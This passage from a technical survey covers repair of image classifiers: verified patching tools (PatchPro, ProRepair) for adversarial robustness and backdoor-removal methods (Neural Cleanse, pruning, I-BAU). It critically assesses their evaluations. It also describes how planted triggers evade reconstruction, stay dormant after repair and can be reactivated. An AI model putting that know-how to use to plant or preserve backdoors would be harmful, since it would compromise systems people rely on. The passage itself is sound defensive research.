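A more recent heuristic tool changes activations instead of weights. In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) record which units respond to clean and to adversarial inputs, then weaken or switch off units that behave differently on the two. They report that changes to a single layer improved accuracy under attack by 55% on average, and that switching off one unit sometimes improved it by 20%. The method requires no retraining, but it does not prove that the remaining units resist other attacks.

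### How PatchPro works

PatchPro leaves the original network N unchanged and adds a separate patch for each listed neighbourhood. On MNIST, each patch is a single linear layer that takes the image and produces one number per class. For an image x in B(x_i, r), the repaired network gives

F(x) = N(x) + P_i(x)

where P_i is the patch for that neighbourhood. (If an image lies in several listed neighbourhoods, F adds all their patches.) The repair has five steps:

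1. Create a patch for each listed image x_i, with required label l = C_N(x_i).
2. Use DeepPoly, the verifier based on linear bounds, to find how far each rival class could lead anywhere in the box.
3. Add up the positive leads and use the total as the loss. Change the patch's weights by gradient descent to lower this loss.
4. If the loss reaches zero, the neighbourhood is proved. If it stays positive after ten rounds of training, split the boxes with the largest remaining losses in two and train again, up to 25 times.
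5. For any image outside the listed neighbourhoods, choose patches by a separate rule, which Chi and colleagues call patch allocation.

The loss in steps 2 and 3 has a simple form. For each rival j, DeepPoly finds a linear function that is never below the rival's lead:

F_j(x) − F_l(x) ≤ a_j·x + b_j for every x in B(x_i, r)

The highest value of the right-hand side in the box is a_j·x_i + b_j + r‖a_j‖₁, by the same calculation as for a linear classifier. The loss is therefore

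Σ_j max(0, a_j·x_i + b_j + r‖a_j‖₁)

Ordinary adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst perturbation an attack has found. PatchPro instead lowers an upper bound on the loss across all allowed perturbations, so a low enough bound proves that the network is locally robust.

In the one-number example from the previous section, the margin is 0.8 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], and correcting the listed failure at x = 1 left the failure at x = −1. Linear bounds show that the rival class leads by at most 0.2 anywhere in the interval. A patch that adds 0.3 to the correct class's score lowers this bound to −0.1, which proves that the correct class wins throughout the interval.

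Splitting the box helps when DeepPoly's bound is too loose. PatchPro halves the box along the coordinate where the box's width times the coordinate's effect on the loss is largest. The bounds on the two halves are usually tighter, but the same patch has to work on both.

### What the guarantee for listed neighbourhoods is worth

On MNIST, PatchPro corrected every listed example and defended every listed neighbourhood with zero drawdown. This held for all three networks, with up to 1,000 neighbourhoods and radii up to 0.3. No other tool in the comparison came close to combining full correction, full defence and zero drawdown.

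However, part of the task becomes easy once F can test whether an input lies in a listed box. Suppose DeepPoly shows that no other class's score exceeds the required class's by more than 50 anywhere in B(x_i, r). A patch that adds 51 to the required class's score throughout the box then gives that class the highest score there. A table could also do this by storing each x_i with its label and returning that label whenever an input is within r of x_i. If no two boxes with different labels overlapped, the table would have perfect scores on all the listed neighbourhoods and no drawdown, without making the network any better at recognising digits.

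A deployed system could still use this guarantee, because it can check from x alone whether x lies in B(x_i, r). The guarantee protects a fixed set of stored images against someone who alters the files, but it would rarely protect a camera's input, since two photographs of the same road sign usually differ by more than 8/255 at some pixel even without an attack.

PatchPro also works on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, where an engineering requirement defines the input set. Chi and colleagues repaired Property 2 on 35 networks that violated it, using one patch for each. All 35 repaired networks satisfied the property, and each gave the same advice as its original on all 5,000 test inputs. ART, which retrains the whole network using a similar loss, also repaired all 35 but changed the advice on 5.2% of the test inputs on average. PRDNN changed it on 88.8%. PatchPro's patch applies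 to exactly the inputs the requirement covers, and a real system can use the five input values to determine whether to apply it.

### The results on images outside the list

PatchPro's most striking results concern test images that nobody listed for repair. The allocation rule looks at the clean image x0 and chooses every patch made for a listed image with the same predicted label. If N classifies x0 as a car, F adds all the car patches. It then keeps these patches for every image in B(x0, r):

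F(x) = N(x) + Σ P_j(x), summed over every j with C_N(x_j) = C_N(x0)

On CIFAR-10, Chi and colleagues report these defence rates on test images:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PatchPro | TRADES in the same test | APRNN, CARE and PRDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 2.3% to 4.1% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | 88.3% | 88.3% | 5.0% to 6.7% | 0% |

PatchPro's figures are the same for every list size from 50 to 1,000 examples, and for perturbations of both 4/255 and 8/255. Its VGG19 figure is almost 20 points higher than the robust accuracy Bartoldson and colleagues achieved with a far larger network and far more data.

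The match between the defence rate and clean accuracy is suspicious. The published formula for the defence rate compares F's label with N's, so a perfect defence should score 100%. The reported figures make sense if only correctly classified images counted as defended and AutoAttack failed on every one of them. The same match appears on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, where the defence rate and clean accuracy are both 64.4% for one network and both 68.2% for the other.

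The allocation rule may explain this, because it chooses patches based on N's prediction for the clean image. The patches therefore give F that prediction before the attack begins. If the car patches raise the score for "car" enough, no perturbation within the box can change the label. A rule that ignored the perturbed image and repeated the prediction for the clean one would also score exactly 93.4% and 88.3%.

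One experiment in the paper supports this explanation. Chi and colleagues used a single patch for all neighbourhoods, so the choice of patch could no longer pass on the clean prediction. The defence rate on test images fell to between 1.4% and 7.9%, and the patch corrected only 8% to 18% of the listed examples. They concluded that several patches work better than one. The result also suggests that most of the protection comes from choosing the right patch and little from what the patches learn about images.

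The training method for the CIFAR-10 patches suggests the same thing. Training on MNIST stops once no rival class can outscore the patch's own label, but on CIFAR-10 it keeps lowering the loss below zero, so each patch favours its own label more and more strongly.

### What a deployed system could do

A deployed classifier receives only x, which may already be perturbed, so it could apply the allocation rule only to x, not to x0. If the attack has made N classify a car as a ship, the rule will select the ship patches, which favour the wrong label. The repaired network would then probably make the same mistake with a larger margin. Chi and colleagues do not report testing the rule on perturbed inputs.

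The evaluation also does not describe a single classifier, because the label it gives an input can depend on the starting point. In the earlier one-number example, the classifier switches from 0 to 1 at 0.6 and the radius is 0.1, so the input 0.6 lies within the neighbourhoods of both 0.55 and 0.65. The evaluation uses the patches for label 0 when it starts from 0.55 and those for label 1 when it starts from 0.65. Both tests can therefore count as successful defences while giving 0.6 different labels, although a deployed classifier has to give it one label.

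Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may choose unsuitable patches when N misclassifies an input. They suggest using an existing method to detect adversarial examples and recover their correct labels with high probability. If such a method worked reliably, it would itself provide most of the defence, and an attacker could try to fool both it and the network. The held-out results are therefore not comparable with robust accuracy on RobustBench, where the attacked network receives only the perturbed image.

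### Repair without a proof, and a weak baseline

The CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet repairs also lack the proof that PatchPro can give on MNIST. DeepPoly's bounds become too loose and require too much computation over many layers, so Chi and colleagues moved the repair to the last part of the network. They ran PGD and the fast gradient sign method on each listed image, recorded the values entering the network's final layers, and took the smallest box containing them. PatchPro then trained the patch to give the right label throughout this box.

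An untested attack could produce values outside the box, so a proof over the box does not cover all of B(x_i, r). AutoAttack found no adversarial example in any of the listed neighbourhoods after the repair, which is good evidence of local robustness but does not certify it.

The comparison with TRADES is also weaker than it looks. The running time of TRADES on VGG19 rose from 69 seconds with 50 samples to 815 seconds with 1,000, which suggests that Chi and colleagues trained it only on the listed samples. The original TRADES network, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, has a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with less than 7% in this comparison.

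On Tiny ImageNet, TRADES defended between 97.2% and 100% of the listed neighbourhoods but at most 7.3% of the test images, and it reduced clean accuracy by 43 to 65 percentage points. Training on a few hundred images can evidently make a large network robust around those images without making it robust around new ones. The experiments show that TRADES repairs networks poorly when data is scarce, but they don't show that PatchPro is better than adversarial training on a full data set.

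### How ProRepair works

ProRepair (Ma et al., 2025) produces a single network that processes all inputs the same way, without patches or a rule for choosing between them. It changes only the early layers, because large changes to the final layers also move the class boundaries for ordinary images.

To repair a region, ProRepair first computes linear lower bounds on the margins over the whole box. If they are all at least zero, the region is proved robust. Otherwise, it adds up the bounds that are still negative and finds the input where their sum is lowest. Because the sum is linear, ProRepair can find this input without a search, by setting each coordinate to its lower or upper limit according to the sign of its coefficient. It therefore examines one promising corner of the box instead of all 65,536.

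ProRepair then runs the network on that corner. If the output is wrong, it repairs the point in two stages. First, it starts from the features of the failing input and looks for a small box of features nearby that the final layers provably classify correctly. To find one, it bounds the final layers' outputs over a box, moves the centre to the point in the box where the violated bounds look best, and repeats until the whole box passes. Second, it trains the early layers to move the input's features towards the centre of that box.

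Correcting one bad point often corrects its surroundings, because the network's output changes continuously. ProRepair recomputes the bounds and, wherever they are still negative, splits the region in two. It splits along the coordinate with the largest product of width and effect on the violated bounds, much as PatchPro does. It stops once it has verified every piece or the number of pieces exceeds 10,000.

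### ProRepair on collision avoidance

Ma and colleagues tried to repair Property 2 on 36 ACAS Xu networks. ProRepair succeeded on all 36 and APRNN on eight. The researchers had to divide the input region into more than 500 pieces before running APRNN, while ProRepair divided the region itself and finished with between 22 and 445 pieces. ProRepair took between 0.9 and 21 seconds per network. A complete verifier helped check the pieces that linear bounds could not settle.

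The choice of where to split affected ProRepair's results. When Ma and colleagues always split the widest coordinate, regardless of its effect on the output, ProRepair repaired 34 of the 36 networks and needed more than twice as many steps on average.

The ProRepair evaluation did not measure how much the repairs changed the networks' other advice, because the original training and test data are not public. PatchPro has an advantage here because Chi and colleagues sampled 5,000 inputs and found no changes in the advice. ProRepair alters weights that affect every input, so a 100% success rate on Property 2 does not show whether the repaired networks still give good advice elsewhere.

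### ProRepair on images

For the image tests, Ma and colleagues took training images on which the network failed and let the first k non-zero values in each image vary by up to 0.1 on MNIST or 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The other pixels stayed fixed. Each repair in the main experiment covered one box, meaning the set of inputs allowed for one image.

| Data set | Free coordinates | ProRepair | APRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
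| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 of 3,072 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 of 3,072 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 of 3,072 | 50 of 50 | Not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 160 of 3,072 | 41 of 50 | Not reported |

ProRepair also preserved more of the network's accuracy. With 16 free pixels on MNIST, APRNN's worst repair lowered accuracy by 20.1 percentage points, while ProRepair's accuracy stayed close to the original and each repair took less than a second. ProRepair could also repair up to 20 boxes at once, but these boxes had at most 16 free pixels on MNIST and 10 free coordinates on CIFAR-10.

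These are large improvements over APRNN but still far from local robustness as researchers usually define it. The largest CIFAR-10 boxes let about 5% of the coordinates vary, at a quarter of the usual radius. The boxes also vary the first non-zero coordinates, whereas an attacker would choose the most useful ones.

In one experiment where all 784 MNIST pixels could vary, ProRepair succeeded on 49 of 50 images. The radius was 0.001, 300 times smaller than the customary 0.3. This is about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, so the box around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image, and for such images the repair amounts to correcting a single point.

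Much of this limit comes from the verifier. Ma and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with three ways of computing bounds. With 20 free coordinates, ProRepair made at least 49 of 50 repairs with each method. With 160, it made none with simple interval bounds, 34 with a faster version of linear bounds, and 41 with the most precise linear bounds. When the bounds are loose, ProRepair keeps splitting a region that may already be safe, and reaches its limit on the number of pieces before it can prove the region safe.

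The region-wise image tests measure whether each box was repaired and how accurate the network remained on ordinary images. They do not include a new attack on test images outside those boxes, so they give no evidence that repairing a few boxes makes a network more robust around other images.

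## How well can a backdoor be removed?

How well a backdoor can be removed depends largely on what data the defender has. A defender who has caught a few triggered inputs can directly correct the network's outputs on them and check whether the repair carries over to other triggered inputs. A defender with only clean images must work out what the trigger looks like, or weaken whatever parts of the network might respond to it. Either defender can often stop a trigger from working on most images, but showing that the backdoor is gone is much harder.

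### With fifty triggered inputs

ProRepair, the tool that corrects a network's early layers, needs triggered inputs and their correct labels. To test it, Ma and colleagues added a trigger to every test image, drew 50 misclassified images from a pool of 1,000 for the repair, and kept all the images outside the pool for testing. For CIFAR-10, that left 9,000 triggered images that the tool had never seen. These are the results for ResNet-18:

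| Trigger | Unseen triggered images labelled correctly, before | After | Clean accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch, one target class | 12.1% | 89.8% | 93.6% | 90.5% |
| BadNets patch, several target classes | 3.0% | 86.7% | 94.9% | 93.4% |
| Blended pattern | 10.0% | 68.0% | 94.8% | 90.4% |
| Pattern designed to excite chosen units | 10.0% | 62.4% | 94.4% | 92.1% |

Each repair took less than two seconds. The gains are large for 50 images, but when the backdoor has a single target class, the percentages include images that already belong to that class. If the repaired network labels all of those correctly, it correctly labels about 64% of the other images with the blended pattern. The results were also worse with more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the share of images with a blended trigger that were labeled correctly rose only from 1.0% to 32.8%,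 while clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 70.6%.

ProRepair corrected all 50 listed images in each of these tests, including the CIFAR-100 test in which about two-thirds of the unseen images stayed wrong. The proof covers only those 50 images. PRDNN and APRNN also corrected all 50 images with the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, but their repaired networks correctly labelled only 36.6% and 30.2% of the unseen ones, respectively.

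In the linear classifier from earlier sections, setting the planted corner weight to zero corrects every triggered digit. A repair could instead raise the weights of pixels that are bright in the 50 listed digits, which would correct those digits but leave the backdoor in place for digits with a different shape.

Unseen triggered images are therefore much better evidence than the listed ones. But they test only one trigger, applied the same way as in the repair, so they don't show whether the repair works against a stronger version or a second trigger. Ma and colleagues also report how many labels are correct rather than how often the attack succeeds, so some of the remaining errors may be labels other than the attacker's.

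Ma and colleagues compared ProRepair with SEAM, a method that makes a network unlearn its backdoor, and gave SEAM an extra 1% of the clean training data. On the blended CIFAR-10 trigger, SEAM reached 28.7% on unseen triggered images and reduced clean accuracy to 65.5%. They found that SEAM generally improved with more clean data, so the comparison mainly shows which method works better when data is scarce.

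### Reconstructing the trigger from clean images

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut. If a small patch sends every image to one label, then changing images to that label should take a smaller alteration than changing them to any other. The defender needs the network and a set of correctly labelled clean images, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Pick a label t and search for a pattern k and a mask m that make the network give almost every clean image that label, with as small a mask as possible.
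2. Repeat the search for every label.
3. Compare the sizes of the masks and flag any label whose mask is unusually small.
4. Add the reconstructed trigger to clean images, keep their correct labels, and train the network briefly on them.

Writing T(x) for an image with this pattern and mask applied, the search in the first step minimises, over the clean images,

L(T(x), t) + λ‖m‖₁

where ‖m‖₁ adds up the mask's values. The program adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still receive label t.

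For the third step, Wang and colleagues measure how far each mask's size is from the median. Suppose the masks for five labels have sizes 14, 80, 90, 100 and 115. The median is 90, the distances from it are 76, 10, 0, 10 and 25, and the median of those distances is 10. Multiplying this by 1.4826, a standard correction for normally distributed data, gives 14.8. The smallest mask is 76/14.8 = 5.1 of these units below the median, well past the threshold of 2.

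Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored network exceeded the threshold and no clean one did. They then patched the backdoored networks with a single pass over a sample of the training data, usually 10% of it, with the reconstructed trigger added to a fifth of the images. The middle columns give the attack success rate of the true trigger:

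| Network | Before | After training with reconstructed trigger | With true trigger | With clean images only | Change in clean accuracy with reconstructed trigger, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% | −0.9 |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% | −3.6 |
| YouTube faces | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% | +0.4 |
| PubFig faces | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% | +1.7 |
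| Trojan Square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% | +8.4 |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | +7.4 |

The last two are face-recognition networks with triggers designed to activate particular units. Planting those backdoors had lowered their accuracy on clean inputs, which explains why further training raised it so much.

The reconstructed trigger need not look like the original. For MNIST the two were close, with a reconstructed mask of size 12 and an original trigger that was a 16-pixel square. For Trojan Square, the search found a pattern less than a tenth of the original's size, in a different part of the image. Training against this pattern still reduced the real trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

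### When reconstruction fails

The size comparison works only if the trigger is small and most labels have no trigger. Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square trigger on 32 × 32 traffic signs and could no longer detect the backdoor once the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The comparison also failed when more than 8 of the 43 sign classes had separate triggers, because small masks were no longer unusual. The search still recovered those triggers. When all 43 classes had one, patching every class reduced the average attack success rate to 2.8%, so a defender who distrusts the comparison can skip it and patch them all.

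If a network has several triggers for the same label, one round of detection and patching can leave some of them working, because each search returns only one pattern. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers with the same target label in a traffic-sign network, each a white square in a different position in the image. The first round removed only one trigger. After three rounds, each trigger's attack success rate was below 5%.

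A backdoor may also work only on images of one class, such as stop signs. The search must then be run for each pair of source and target classes, so 43 classes require 1,806 searches instead of 43. Even the ordinary search would have taken 5.2 hours for the 1,283 people in the YouTube data without a shortcut Wang and colleagues added, which drops unpromising labels early.

A label can have an unusually small mask even if nobody planted a trigger for it, as one would expect from the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found. In the YouTube network, the size comparison flagged 23 labels that had no planted trigger. Patching these labels lowered accuracy by less than 1%, so false alarms matter more when investigating an attack than when repairing the network.

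### Pruning

Pruning removes units instead of retraining the network to ignore a particular pattern. Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg proposed Fine-Pruning in 2018. The defender runs clean images through the network, records how active each unit in a late layer is, and removes the least active units until clean accuracy starts to fall. Fine-tuning on clean images then recovers some of the lost accuracy and may weaken what remains of the backdoor.

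Fine-Pruning relies on the backdoor using separate units that are inactive on clean images. A unit that detects a white corner pixel, for example, outputs zero for every clean MNIST digit and would be among the first pruned. Units that respond to both the trigger and ordinary features are active on clean images, so Fine-Pruning keeps them. Wang and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning rapidly reduced the accuracy of their traffic-sign network.

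They also used their reconstructed trigger to choose which units to prune, removing those it activated most. In the traffic-sign network, the most activated 1% of units in the second-to-last layer were enough to activate the backdoor, but they had to remove nearly 30% to disable it, evidently because other units could also activate it. This lowered clean accuracy by 5.1 points. In the YouTube network, where that layer has only 160 units, reducing the attack success rate to 1.6% lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked much better. It brought the attack success rate below 1% in all four networks with BadNets-style triggers and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points, but a defender may have to try several layers to find the right one.

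Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which Dongxian Wu and Yisen Wang introduced in 2021, finds suspicious units without reconstructing a trigger. It perturbs the network rather than the image. For example, a backdoor unit might compute ReLU(s − 0.8), where s is a weighted sum of earlier values. On a clean image s is 0.6, so the unit outputs 0, and with the trigger s is 3, so it outputs 2.2. If the unit's weights are increased by 40% and its bias is shrunk by 40%, its output on the same clean image becomes ReLU(0.84 − 0.48) = 0.36, and it starts to push the image towards the attacker's label even without the trigger.

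The method gives each unit a mask value between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. It repeatedly searches for small changes to the units that raise the loss on clean images, then adjusts the masks to lower both this worst-case loss and the ordinary loss. Finally, it removes the units with the lowest masks. This works if small changes activate backdoor units more easily than they disrupt ordinary ones. A backdoor spread over many insensitive units would be harder to find this way.

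### Unlearning the worst shared perturbation

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, turn backdoor removal into a min-max problem. Their method, I-BAU, uses n clean images x_i with correct labels y_i and looks for weights θ that

minimise max { (1/n) Σ_i L(x_i + δ, y_i) : ‖δ‖₂ ≤ C }

I-BAU resembles adversarial training, except that it applies the same perturbation δ to every image. Suppose one image fails only when a pixel gets brighter and another only when the same pixel gets darker. Adversarial training can cause both failures because it perturbs each image separately, but no single δ can. The average loss under the worst shared δ is never higher than the average loss when each image gets its own worst perturbation, so with the same bound, I-BAU gives the network an easier task.

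The inner search maximises the loss for the correct labels because the defender doesn't know the attacker's target. This avoids a separate search for each class, so the method suits backdoors with several targets.

An obvious approach is to alternate between finding δ and training the network on the altered images. Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times with an existing method for finding universal perturbations. The attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, and differed greatly between runs. They attribute this partly to treating δ as fixed during the weight update, which is justified when δ is the true maximum but not when the search stops early.

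I-BAU therefore estimates how δ would move if the weights changed. Take a single weight θ = 2 and the loss

H(δ, θ) = θδ − δ²/2

The worst δ equals θ, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2, and its gradient at θ = 2 is 2. If the inner search stops halfway, at δ = 1, treating δ as fixed gives a gradient of 1, half the correct value. I-BAU adds a second term, the slope of the loss in δ (here 1) multiplied by the estimated rate at which δ changes with θ (also 1). The total is 2, the correct gradient. In a deep network this correction is only approximate, and the convergence proof assumes strong convexity, which deep networks' losses generally lack.

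Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU still worked with only 100 clean images, while none of the six defences they compared it with gave acceptable results. In the single-target setting, it was more than 13 times faster than the fastest of the six. They also found that choosing a large bound C had no noticeable effect on clean accuracy, which helps because the defender doesn't know the trigger's size.

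The formula assumes that adding one bounded pattern to every image can imitate the trigger. Warping and input-dependent triggers break this assumption because they change each image differently. Later tests in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggest that I-BAU can work anyway. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.5% for a warping trigger and from 95.1% to 1.1% for an input-dependent one. It was less dependable on CIFAR-100, where it never brought the rate down to 10% for the warping trigger with one architecture or for the input-dependent trigger with another.

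### What a stable average accuracy can hide

Most evaluations of backdoor repair report the attack success rate and the average clean accuracy. Song and colleagues asked whether a good average means that each class keeps its accuracy. If one class in a hundred loses 52 points and nothing else changes, the average falls by only 0.52 points. If another class gains 52 points, the average stays the same.

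The researchers planted BadNets, warping and input-dependent triggers in networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs. They then ran each of six repair methods three times, using clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. Each method produced several versions of the repaired network, such as those at different stages of training or with different numbers of units removed. Among the versions with an attack success rate of at most 10%, they chose the one with the highest clean accuracy. They looked at individual classes only after making this choice.

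These results are for the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-100, where the attack success rate was 88.9% before repair. Neural attention distillation trains the network to imitate the internal activity of a fine-tuned copy, and D3 pushes the weights away from their backdoored values.

| Repair | Attack success rate | Change in average clean accuracy, in points | Loss in the worst-hit class, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
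| Fine-tuning | 1.8% | −0.6 | 13.7 |
| Fine-Pruning | 3.7% | −0.6 | 16.0 |
| Neural attention distillation | 0.9% | −9.0 | 30.3 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 5.7% | −1.9 | 52.0 |
| I-BAU | 0.8% | −4.6 | 29.0 |
| D3 | 2.1% | −7.7 | 29.7 |

A defense can raise average accuracy while sharply reducing accuracy on individual classes. D3 reduced the attack success rate of the input-dependent trigger on CIFAR-100 to 0.05% and raised average accuracy by 0.7 points, but the worst-hit class lost 25 points. I-BAU also raised average accuracy by 0.7 points against the same kind of trigger on traffic signs, but one class lost 25.2 points.

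Across the whole study, average clean accuracy stayed level or rose in 27 of the 48 combinations of data set, trigger and repair method. In 13 of these 27, the worst-hit class still lost at least 10 points of accuracy. None of the 13 involved CIFAR-10, where the largest class loss among the 27 was 2.9 points. The problem of a stable average hiding a large loss in one class therefore seems to matter most when there are many classes.

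Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. If 20 of them switched at random between right and wrong, the net change in accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and the largest fall among 100 such classes would typically be about 11 points. The smallest traffic-sign classes have only 60 test images. Chance is much less likely to explain losses of 25 or 52 points.

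The 52-point loss was in the attacker's target class. A plausible reason is that the units pushing triggered images towards that class also help the network recognise its genuine members. But checking only the target class would usually miss the worst-hit class, because in 36 of the 48 combinations the target class was not the worst hit in any run. Different repairs also tended to harm different classes. When Song and colleagues compared the most affected classes under pairs of repair methods, the median overlap was 0.22, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no shared classes.

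Defenders who have only clean images could not reproduce this procedure exactly, because choosing a version with an attack success rate below 10% requires the real trigger. The version they choose might therefore be worse on both measures.

The fine-tuning result also seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that BadNets triggers still had a success rate above 93% after training on clean images. Wang and colleagues made only one pass over their data, while Song and colleagues chose the best of several stages, so the length or settings of the training probably explain much of the difference. But fine-tuning isn't a general solution, because on the main architectures it never brought the input-dependent trigger's success rate down to 10%.

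### Does a low attack success rate mean that the backdoor is gone?

An attack success rate measures how well one trigger works on one version of the network. A defender who has only a reconstructed trigger can measure only that trigger's success rate, which can be badly misleading. When Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the units in one layer of the Trojan Square network, their reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked on 87.3% of images because it activated different units. Unlearning worked far better on the same network, but a defender without the original trigger could not have confirmed this.

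Traces of the backdoor can remain in the weights even when the real trigger rarely succeeds. In the linear example, suppose a repair shrinks the planted corner weight from −5 to −0.9. A triggered digit now scores 0.1 instead of −4, so the classifier labels it correctly. If later training moves that weight to −1.1, the label flips again. An attacker could also change each of the other 783 pixels by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, reducing it by 0.157. That is enough to flip the triggered digit, which scores 0.1, but not the clean digit, which scores 1.

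Researchers have found both effects in deep networks. In a 2024 study cited by Song and colleagues, Rui Min and colleagues found that repaired networks with low attack success rates can quickly recover the backdoor when fine-tuned again on data that includes a few triggered examples. They attribute this to repairs that leave the weights too close to their backdoored values. The same year, Mingli Zhu and colleagues showed that backdoors can lie dormant after repair, and that an attacker can reactivate them with an altered trigger without retraining the network.

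Any network will learn a backdoor from enough triggered examples, so relearning alone does not show that an old one remained after the repair. The test is to compare how quickly the repaired network learns the trigger with how quickly a network that never had the backdoor does. If the repaired network learns it much faster, the repair did not fully remove the backdoor.

Moving the weights further from where they started, as D3 does, might make a repair last longer, but it can also reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, D3 lowered average clean accuracy by more than 7 points for both the BadNets and the warping trigger, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by 0.6 points for BadNets and raised it by 2.0 for the warping trigger. Song and colleagues measured how the repairs affected clean accuracy but not how easily the backdoors returned, so their results don't show whether D3's repairs last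 longer.

Some defences leave the backdoor in place and correct the network's output instead. *RePAIR* (Brosch and Maag, 2026) does this for networks that assign a class to each pixel of a street scene or medical scan, where a trigger might make the network label a car's pixels as road. Brosch and Maag observed that the trigger can change the network's final decision more than its internal features, which often still indicate a car. Their program compares the two while the network is running and corrects pixels where they disagree.

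Brosch and Maag derive an upper bound on the attack success rate. Suppose the trigger originally works on 95% of the targeted pixels, the program misses 5% of the attacked pixels, and its correction fails on 10% of those it finds. The bound is then 0.95 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or about 14%, plus the share of pixels that the program wrongly changes to the attacker's class. The program doesn't change the network's weights, so anyone who runs the network without it still has the original backdoor.

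## Does repairing one defect repair the other?

Repairing one defect does not generally repair the other. A robustness repair blocks any trigger that fits inside the repaired neighbourhoods, but many triggers don't fit. In experiments with triggers outside those neighbourhoods, adversarial training has prevented some backdoors and left others working perfectly. Removing a backdoor leaves a network's ordinary adversarial examples in place.

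### What follows from the definitions

Suppose the repaired network F is locally robust at x with radius r, and the trigger changes no pixel of x by more than r. Then T(x) lies in B(x, r), so

C_F(T(x)) = C_F(x)

and the trigger cannot change the label. This holds whoever trained the network and whatever the trigger looks like. If the trigger changes even one pixel by more than r, T(x) is outside the box, and local robustness at x implies nothing about its label.

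Certified accuracy therefore limits the attack success rate. If F is correct and provably robust on a share a of the images outside the target class, a trigger that fits in the box can succeed on at most 1 − a of them. The standard CNN-7 network in the 2026 verification competition had a certified accuracy of 66.0% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. If the share is similar when the target class is excluded, a trigger within 2/255 can succeed on at most about 34% of the remaining images. At 8/255, certified accuracy was 35.5%, so the limit is much weaker, at 64.5%. Robust accuracy gives no such limit, because an attack that found no adversarial example may have missed the trigger.

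Even a perfect backdoor repair can leave adversarial examples, because it would only produce the network that honest training would have produced. That network can have an adversarial example near every test image it labels correctly, as the 0.0% robust accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 training shows.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, trace backdoors to spare capacity in the learning problem. They define memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of classifier can label arbitrarily while still labelling all ordinary inputs correctly. For two-class problems, they prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor through poisoned data exactly when this capacity, counted over sets of triggered inputs, is at least one. If the clean data occupy only s of d dimensions, a linear classifier has capacity at least d − s.

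The corner pixel in the earlier linear example is one such unused dimension, since it is 0 in every clean digit. Manoj and Blum leave open whether memorisation capacity also helps explain adversarial examples.

### How adversarial training treats poisoned images

Adversarial training can affect a backdoor while the network is still learning it. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to an image of a handwritten 7, labels the image 0, and puts it in the training set. Let a be the largest change the trigger makes to any pixel.

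If a is at most r, the search for the worst perturbation can erase the trigger, leaving an ordinary 7 labeled 0. It can also add the trigger to clean 7s, which keep the label 7, so the trigger no longer predicts the label. Even when a is between r and 2r, the boxes around the clean and triggered images overlap, so no network can be locally robust at both while giving them different labels.

If a is larger than 2r, the boxes don't overlap. The network can then learn to output "7" throughout the first box and "0" throughout the second, so adversarial training may make its response to the trigger more stable.

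Adversarial training may even make clean-label triggers, which attackers add to correctly labelled images of the target class, more effective. It tends to shrink a pixel's weight when a perturbation can subtract more from the score than the pixel adds on average. But a trigger pixel that goes from 0 to 1 adds its full weight, and at r = 0.1 a perturbation can subtract only a tenth of that. Adversarial training would therefore discard many weak cues for the target class and keep the trigger, a strong cue.

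### Experiments that seem to disagree

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, reported that making a network more robust to adversarial examples makes it more vulnerable to backdoors. They experimented on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and wrote in their supplement that the trade-off holds under various conditions. Later work has often repeated the claim. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical paper on watermarks and defences, describes it as the general observation of several empirical studies.

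NeurIPS (2020) published both the paper and a meta-review that gives a narrower interpretation. In that interpretation, robust networks rely on different features from ordinary ones, so they learn triggers more readily when the triggers appear on correctly labelled images. One reviewer wrote that the experiments only "partly support" the finding, and another thought the analysis of its causes was too preliminary.

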